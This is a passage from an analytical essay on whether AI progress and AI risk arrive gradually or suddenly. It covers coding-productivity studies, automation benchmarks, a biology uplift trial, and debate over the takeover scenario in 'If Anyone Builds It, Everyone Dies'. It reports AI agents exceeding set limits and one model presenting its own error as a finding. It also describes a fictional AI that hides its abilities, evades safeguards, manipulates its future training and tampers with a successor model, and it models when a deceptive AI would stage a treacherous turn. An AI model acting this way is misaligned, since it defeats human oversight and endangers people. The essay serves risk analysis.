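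Adoption figures don't settle the question either. Dubach cites three surveys in which 90% to 93% of developers used AI tools, but a developer who asks an AI for help once a month can count the same as one who delegates most of their work to it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured activity directly. They combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on the AI tools each one used. They then compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Their measure of activity was the number of commits, or saved sets of changes to the code:

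| Newest type of tool | Increase in commits, including the effect of earlier tools |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines | 40% |
| Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Autonomous agents, which work alone | 180% |

Interactive agents made the largest difference, multiplying activity by about 1.7. Autonomous agents then multiplied it by about 1.2. Average activity therefore rose in several steps, though some people's activity could have changed abruptly.

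The amount of code grew much more than the number of commits. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools in the study increased lines of code by 741%. If developers still wrote as many lines by hand as before, AI would have written about 88% of the total.

### From written code to released software

Much less of this increase reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that while commits rose 180%, the number of projects rose 50% and releases rose only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. That can be true of writing code even if finished software arrives only a little sooner.

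People still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix it. Scientific American describes engineers who help colleagues with incomplete AI-written software, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to poor AI-generated submissions.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0 neither could replace the other at all. A standard equation in economics shows what 0.25 implies. If writing code (W) and the remaining human work (R) are equally important and both start at 1, then

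output = (½ × W^(−3) + ½ × R^(−3))^(−1/3)

| Code writing | Remaining human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Unchanged | 1.24 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 1.26 times |
| 100 times | Unchanged | 1.26 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

In the first row, the predicted gain in output, based on the measured rise in commits, is 24%, fairly close to the 30% rise in releases. Equal importance is an assumption, and the elasticity comes from the same study, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

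The other rows are more informative about sudden change. Once the work still left to people is the bottleneck, even a tenfold improvement in writing code adds almost nothing to output. But if AI then doubles how much of that work gets done, output doubles. A bottleneck can therefore hold back the effects of progress for years, and those effects can appear quickly once it is removed, as happened in the replication test when Claude Opus 4.6 got past the last stage.

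### Meeting an employee's standard

Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its own staff's work, giving them 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, but it got only one attempt per task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. By the paper's standard, a task is ready for automation only at 100%. Every result would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

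The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. For example, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. None of the six models Hong tested in November met the standard either.

A basic chart-making task had already crossed the threshold. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If other tasks follow one at a time, AI may take over each one quickly while the organization's work as a whole changes gradually.

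The Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Agent | Projects done as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the test's release | 2.5% |
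| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the rise took place between October 2025 and July 2026 and gives the last figure as 16.1%. The log-odds of success rose by about 2 in nine months, or 0.22 a month. At that pace, the success rate would pass 50% in the spring of 2027. The newer models also had better supporting software, so it is less certain how fast the models themselves improved.

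A computer game gives a clearer example of how the difficulty of a threshold affects whether progress looks like a sudden crossing. Epoch AI found that within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at all to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model still won only 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

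### Novices in a biology laboratory

Physical work adds other bottlenecks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only ordinary internet access. The others could also use the best models available in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

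| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling.

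AI had a clearer effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Anyone judging from that result alone would have overestimated how much similar help achieves in a laboratory.

Some of the laboratory obstacles came from the models, which often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models might not make these mistakes. Other obstacles depended on manual skill, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Better models could quickly remove the first kind of obstacle and leave the second in place. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help.

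### When gradual gains have sudden effects

A rough formula describes how long an outcome takes to change once a machine starts to catch up:

time ≈ (width + spread) / relative pace + adoption time

Width is the range of ability over which a single outcome goes from unlikely to likely. Spread is the distance between the thresholds of different rivals or tasks. Relative pace is the machine's rate of improvement minus its rival's. For one chess player of fixed strength, the width is 763 rating points and the spread is zero. Across all chess players, the spread is about 2,000 points, which is why the whole change took half a century.

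On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, AI models' recent progress on the ECI is equivalent to about 520 Elo points a year, ten times the pace of chess programs. At that rate, the same 763-point change would take about a year and a half, and a spread of 2,000 points would add less than four years. Both times would be shorter if AI sped up AI research.

The formula works only if the machine's ability is what limits the outcome. Faster code writing has had a modest effect on releases because people still have to do the rest of the work. Companies also take time to learn the tools and decide how far to trust them, which spreads the effect out further.

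Many of these delays would not slow down an AI system acting against people's wishes. A company has to review software and find customers for it, but a model that copies itself to a vulnerable computer does not have to do either. The slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence that dangerous abilities would also take effect slowly. Laboratory work and active defenders are better reasons to expect delay, because an AI system would have to deal with them even if no one had chosen to adopt it.

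## The takeover scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at thinking and planning, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like today's methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that gains several dangerous abilities and defeats humanity. Critics object that people would see such abilities coming.

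### What Sable does

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable with a new method, so nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. Galvanic gives Sable a set of math problems and lets it think for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and produces over a trillion of these lists. A person would need about 14,000 years to think that many words. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, quotes the main passages in its list of the changes it made.

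Galvanic's several safeguards against escape all worked on earlier models, but during the run Sable's way of thinking changes so much that one of them fails to raise the alarm. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it solves some problems in a way meant to pass chosen thoughts on to its future versions. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention.

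Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model that the company is making from Sable. Sable also builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows. Mowshowitz writes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable uses the virus to justify taking charge.

Bensinger (2025) explains in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable's abilities level off at around human level, so it does not become vastly more intelligent overnight. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI probably will speed up AI research, but they left this out of the story to show that their argument doesn't need it. They based the 16-hour run on OpenAI's o3, which had recently done much better than earlier models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Sable's improvement over the previous model is therefore about as large as the jumps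 developers already produce between models.

### Brains and chain reactions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that steady progress can carry an AI across a threshold beyond which it can do far more. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, they compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 43 left after 1,000 generations if each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, but about 21 billion if each leads to 1.01. Self-replicating AI systems have the same kind of threshold, at the point where each copy produces one successor on average.

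Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's brain and is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, but only humans went to the moon. They argue that if small improvements added up to such a difference once, they could do so again in AI.

Physicists can calculate where a chain reaction starts to grow, but nobody can do this for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know which change in human brains mattered or how close AI is to a similar point. Their argument therefore makes a threshold plausible but can't be used to predict when AI will reach it.

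AI models have also grown by much more than the factor of three or four that separates chimpanzee brains from ours. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That thousandfold increase equals five to six successive increases by a factor of three or four. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these figures to show how quickly AI can grow by such a factor. But the figures also show that models did so several times without opening a gap like the one between apes and humans. Neither point is strong, because parameters are only a loose analogy for brain size.

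Evolution may also be a poor guide because it favored intelligence only indirectly and occasionally, as the online forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out. Human intelligence may have risen quickly because evolution briefly began to favor it strongly. AI developers have been trying to make their systems more capable all along, so AI will not go through a similar shift.

### MacAskill's objection

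The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that AI has improved gradually so far, which makes it unlikely that abilities like Sable's would arrive with so little warning. He argues that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could study systems that resemble the first superintelligence. They could also have large numbers of AI workers try to make the next generation safe, and repeat this with each generation. MacAskill still takes the danger seriously, and has put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%.

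One reply is that an AI's ability to outwit people is the thing to watch, not its intelligence. This ability can jump even if the AI gets smarter by the same small amount every day. The AI might go quickly from outwitting people occasionally to doing so reliably, as chess programs did with each player they overtook.

The reply is correct that gradual progress allows a quick crossing, but the speed should be quantified. In the earlier worked example, where log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of beating a fixed opponent takes about nine months. That is little time to prepare for a takeover, but an AI that kept trying would fail often and visibly for much of that time. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything could make the crossing faster, and whether an AI would try before it was likely to win.

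### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Yudkowsky was already debating these questions in 2008, when he argued that an AI that improves its own design would feed each gain into the next. He expected such a loop to either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thought the difference between humans and chimpanzees suggested a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

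Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the main case against this in 2018. He expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before incredibly powerful AI. For example, AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year should appear before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably years earlier. His test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expects gradual progress because many people work on a technology when it is obviously valuable, and they find and use small improvements before anyone can combine them into a large one.

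The forum essay gives guns as a typical case. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some respects, and they improved gradually through many separate inventions. Aircraft advanced more suddenly because there was little between not flying and flying, and because few people were working on the problem when the Wright brothers made several advances in quick succession. Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in capability despite the enormous effort put into them, because a bomb with a missing part doesn't work at all.

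AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. AI Impacts concentrated on trends where people suspected a jump, so this count overstates how often technologies jump. The essay adds that jumps usually occurred where physical facts required them, as when people switched to a different method of travel or communication.

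AI now attracts enormous effort, unlike early aircraft. But this comparison depends on how one defines the field. Many people worked on flight in the 19th century if balloons count, but few did if only heavier-than-air machines count. Likewise, a new approach to AI could come from an area few people work on, even though many work on AI as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that trends are often easier to see afterwards, as with AlphaGo.

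Christiano has never been certain of a gradual takeoff. According to Bensinger, in 2018 he gave a 30% chance to a fast one. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He then lost the bet. The loss is good evidence that mathematical ability improved faster than Christiano expected, but weaker evidence of a jump, because steady progress at a faster rate would also have lost him the bet.

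Christiano's prediction also concerns how well AI performs and how much it produces. He has said it does not imply that the risk will emerge gradually. The economy could double in four years, as he expects, while the chance of a successful takeover rises from small to large in a few months.

### Several abilities at once

Sable needs to escape, break into computers, deceive people and design a virus. If a takeover requires several abilities, it might resemble the bomb, with nothing happening until the last part is in place. The same worked example shows how much this matters. The table assumes that the abilities are independent, and counts months from the time when an ability, or the last of several, reaches a 50% success rate:

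| What the plan requires | 5% chance of success | 95% chance of success | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 6 months before | 6 months after | 12 months |
| Four abilities that reach 50% together | At about the same time | 9 months after | 9 months |
| Four abilities that reach 50% six months apart | 5 months before | 6 months after | 11 months |
| Four abilities, with three methods for each, all reaching 50% together | 3 months before | 2 months after | 5 months |

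Needing four abilities instead of one delays success but makes the shift from failure to success only slightly faster. Backup methods speed up that shift more. Once each method works fairly often, the three methods for an ability are unlikely to all fail, so the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time when each method works only 77% of the time.

Gary Marcus objects that the book's scenario requires so many improbable steps that it is very unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that Sable tries several routes and plans for many of them to fail. If a plan has four steps and each method has a 50% chance of working, one method per step gives the plan a 6% chance of success, and three independent methods per step give it a 59% chance. But the methods aren't independent if defenders notice the first attempt and block the others, and the backups then help much less.

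The third row of the table best fits what evaluators have seen so far. GPT-6 Astra could take over a test network that had no security team, while models were only beginning to show the judgment needed to design useful experiments. In that row, the first ability reaches 50% a year and a half before the last, which gives people warning and time to study it. They would not have this warning for an ability nobody tests. The early abilities also keep improving while the last one develops, so an AI that acquired the last one would already be very good at the others.

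### Defenders with AI of their own

In the story, Sable faces people with roughly today's defenses. MacAskill expects defenders to have AI too by then. If attackers' progress added 0.5 a month to the log-odds of success and defenders' progress subtracted 0.3, the chance of success would take more than two years to rise from 5% to 95%, compared with about one year without the defenders' progress.

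A defender who always has slightly older models is at a disadvantage, though. If an attack has a 50% chance of success when both sides use the same model, it has an 82% chance when defenders are three months behind. Defenders could be behind if an AI turned on people from inside the company that built it, since companies keep their newest models to themselves for a time.

Defenders would also have to trust their AI. Sable tampers with the model that Galvanic is making from it, so anyone who used that model for protection would be relying on the attacker. Bensinger doubts that AI helpers will work out how to make stronger AI safe, because he thinks a system too weak to notice that its aims differ from people's is probably also too weak to do the research. That may be true of the hardest theoretical work, but finding software flaws and watching for intruders are narrower tasks, and people can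 check many of the results.

AI that speeds up AI research would make all these changes faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up.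 If the pace did double, a three-month lag would give the attacker in the example a 95% chance instead of 82%. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that doubling overall progress may require AI to make researchers' work about ten times faster, since they also need computing power for experiments. MacAskill's best guess is that full automation would fit three to five years of progress into one. So far, a partial speed-up has come before full automation, which favors Christiano on the shape of the change but also makes Yudkowsky's feedback loop more plausible.

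### Waiting until it can win

An AI might also hide that its aims differ from people's until it can act on its own aims successfully. Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI with such aims would cooperate, because people who trusted it would give it more freedom and resources. Once it was strong enough, it would stop cooperating. Its behavior could change in a day even if its ability had risen steadily.

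Bensinger illustrates this with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but testing the general's loyalty before a coup could succeed doesn't reliably show what he will do once one could. MIRI therefore thinks gradual progress helps little. It gives people many chances to test a system that can't yet take over, but testing one that can means risking a takeover.

How long would such a system wait? Suppose that success is worth the same to it whenever it comes, and that failing and being replaced are equally bad. Waiting a month raises its chance of success, p, by about r × p × (1 − p), where r is the monthly rise in log-odds. But there is also a monthly risk, h, that its developer replaces it first. Waiting pays as long as r × (1 − p) is greater than h, so the system should act when

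p = 1 − h/r

| Monthly risk of replacement | Chance of success at which to act, if r = 0.5 | Chance of success at which to act, if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 45% | 10% | 55% |

An AI system that expects to stay in operation waits until a takeover is almost sure to succeed, so people see no failed attempts. If it expects to be replaced soon, it acts even though it will probably fail. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive, so faster AI research could remove some of the early warnings and leave less time to respond to the rest.

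The lead on Epoch AI's index has recently changed every seven or eight weeks. If each model lost its opportunity when it lost the lead, h would be above 0.5, and at the slower pace the model would have no reason to wait. But developers keep using older models for some time, and a model might not mind being replaced by a successor with the same aims. Sable tries to arrange for such a successor by influencing its own future training.

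A treacherous turn would also require a system to know when people are testing it. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. This doesn't show that any model is using the skill to hide its aims.

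### Early failures as warnings

The main argument against a surprise of this kind is that weaker systems would act too early and fail where people could see it. To wait, a system needs patience and good judgment about its own chances, and AI systems will probably become capable of harmful action before they have much of either. There will also be many systems. If 20 had harmful aims and each had a 10% chance of acting too soon, the chance of at least one visible failure would be 88%. That figure is correct only if the systems are independent, and systems that developers trained in similar ways might all be patient or all be reckless.

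Several incidents in 2026 look like early failures. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers also saw GPT-6 Astra go beyond the limits they had set.

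A gradual view predicts warnings like these. The agents overstepped while they were still failing, and people discovered and published what they had done. The incidents are also evidence against the idea that today's models all wait for a good opportunity to overstep.

These incidents are less clear as evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to complete the task they had been given, and AISI is unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Carelessness about limits is dangerous in a capable system, but it is a different problem from a hidden plan to gain control. A system patiently pursuing such a plan would have caused no incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

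Even clear warnings help only if people respond to them. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, argues that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one try at making powerful AI safe. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she adds that she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety, and that she would agree the risk is unacceptably high. Mowshowitz replies that even "slow" progress is now so fast that there will in effect be one try, preceded by many obvious warnings that people are ignoring.

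AISI's disclosure is a small counterexample, since the institute investigated the incident and announced changes. Deciding what to change in the models is harder. If developers train a model until it stops overstepping in tests, they may have removed the cause or taught the model to recognize the tests. Both would look like success until the model faced a situation they had not tested.
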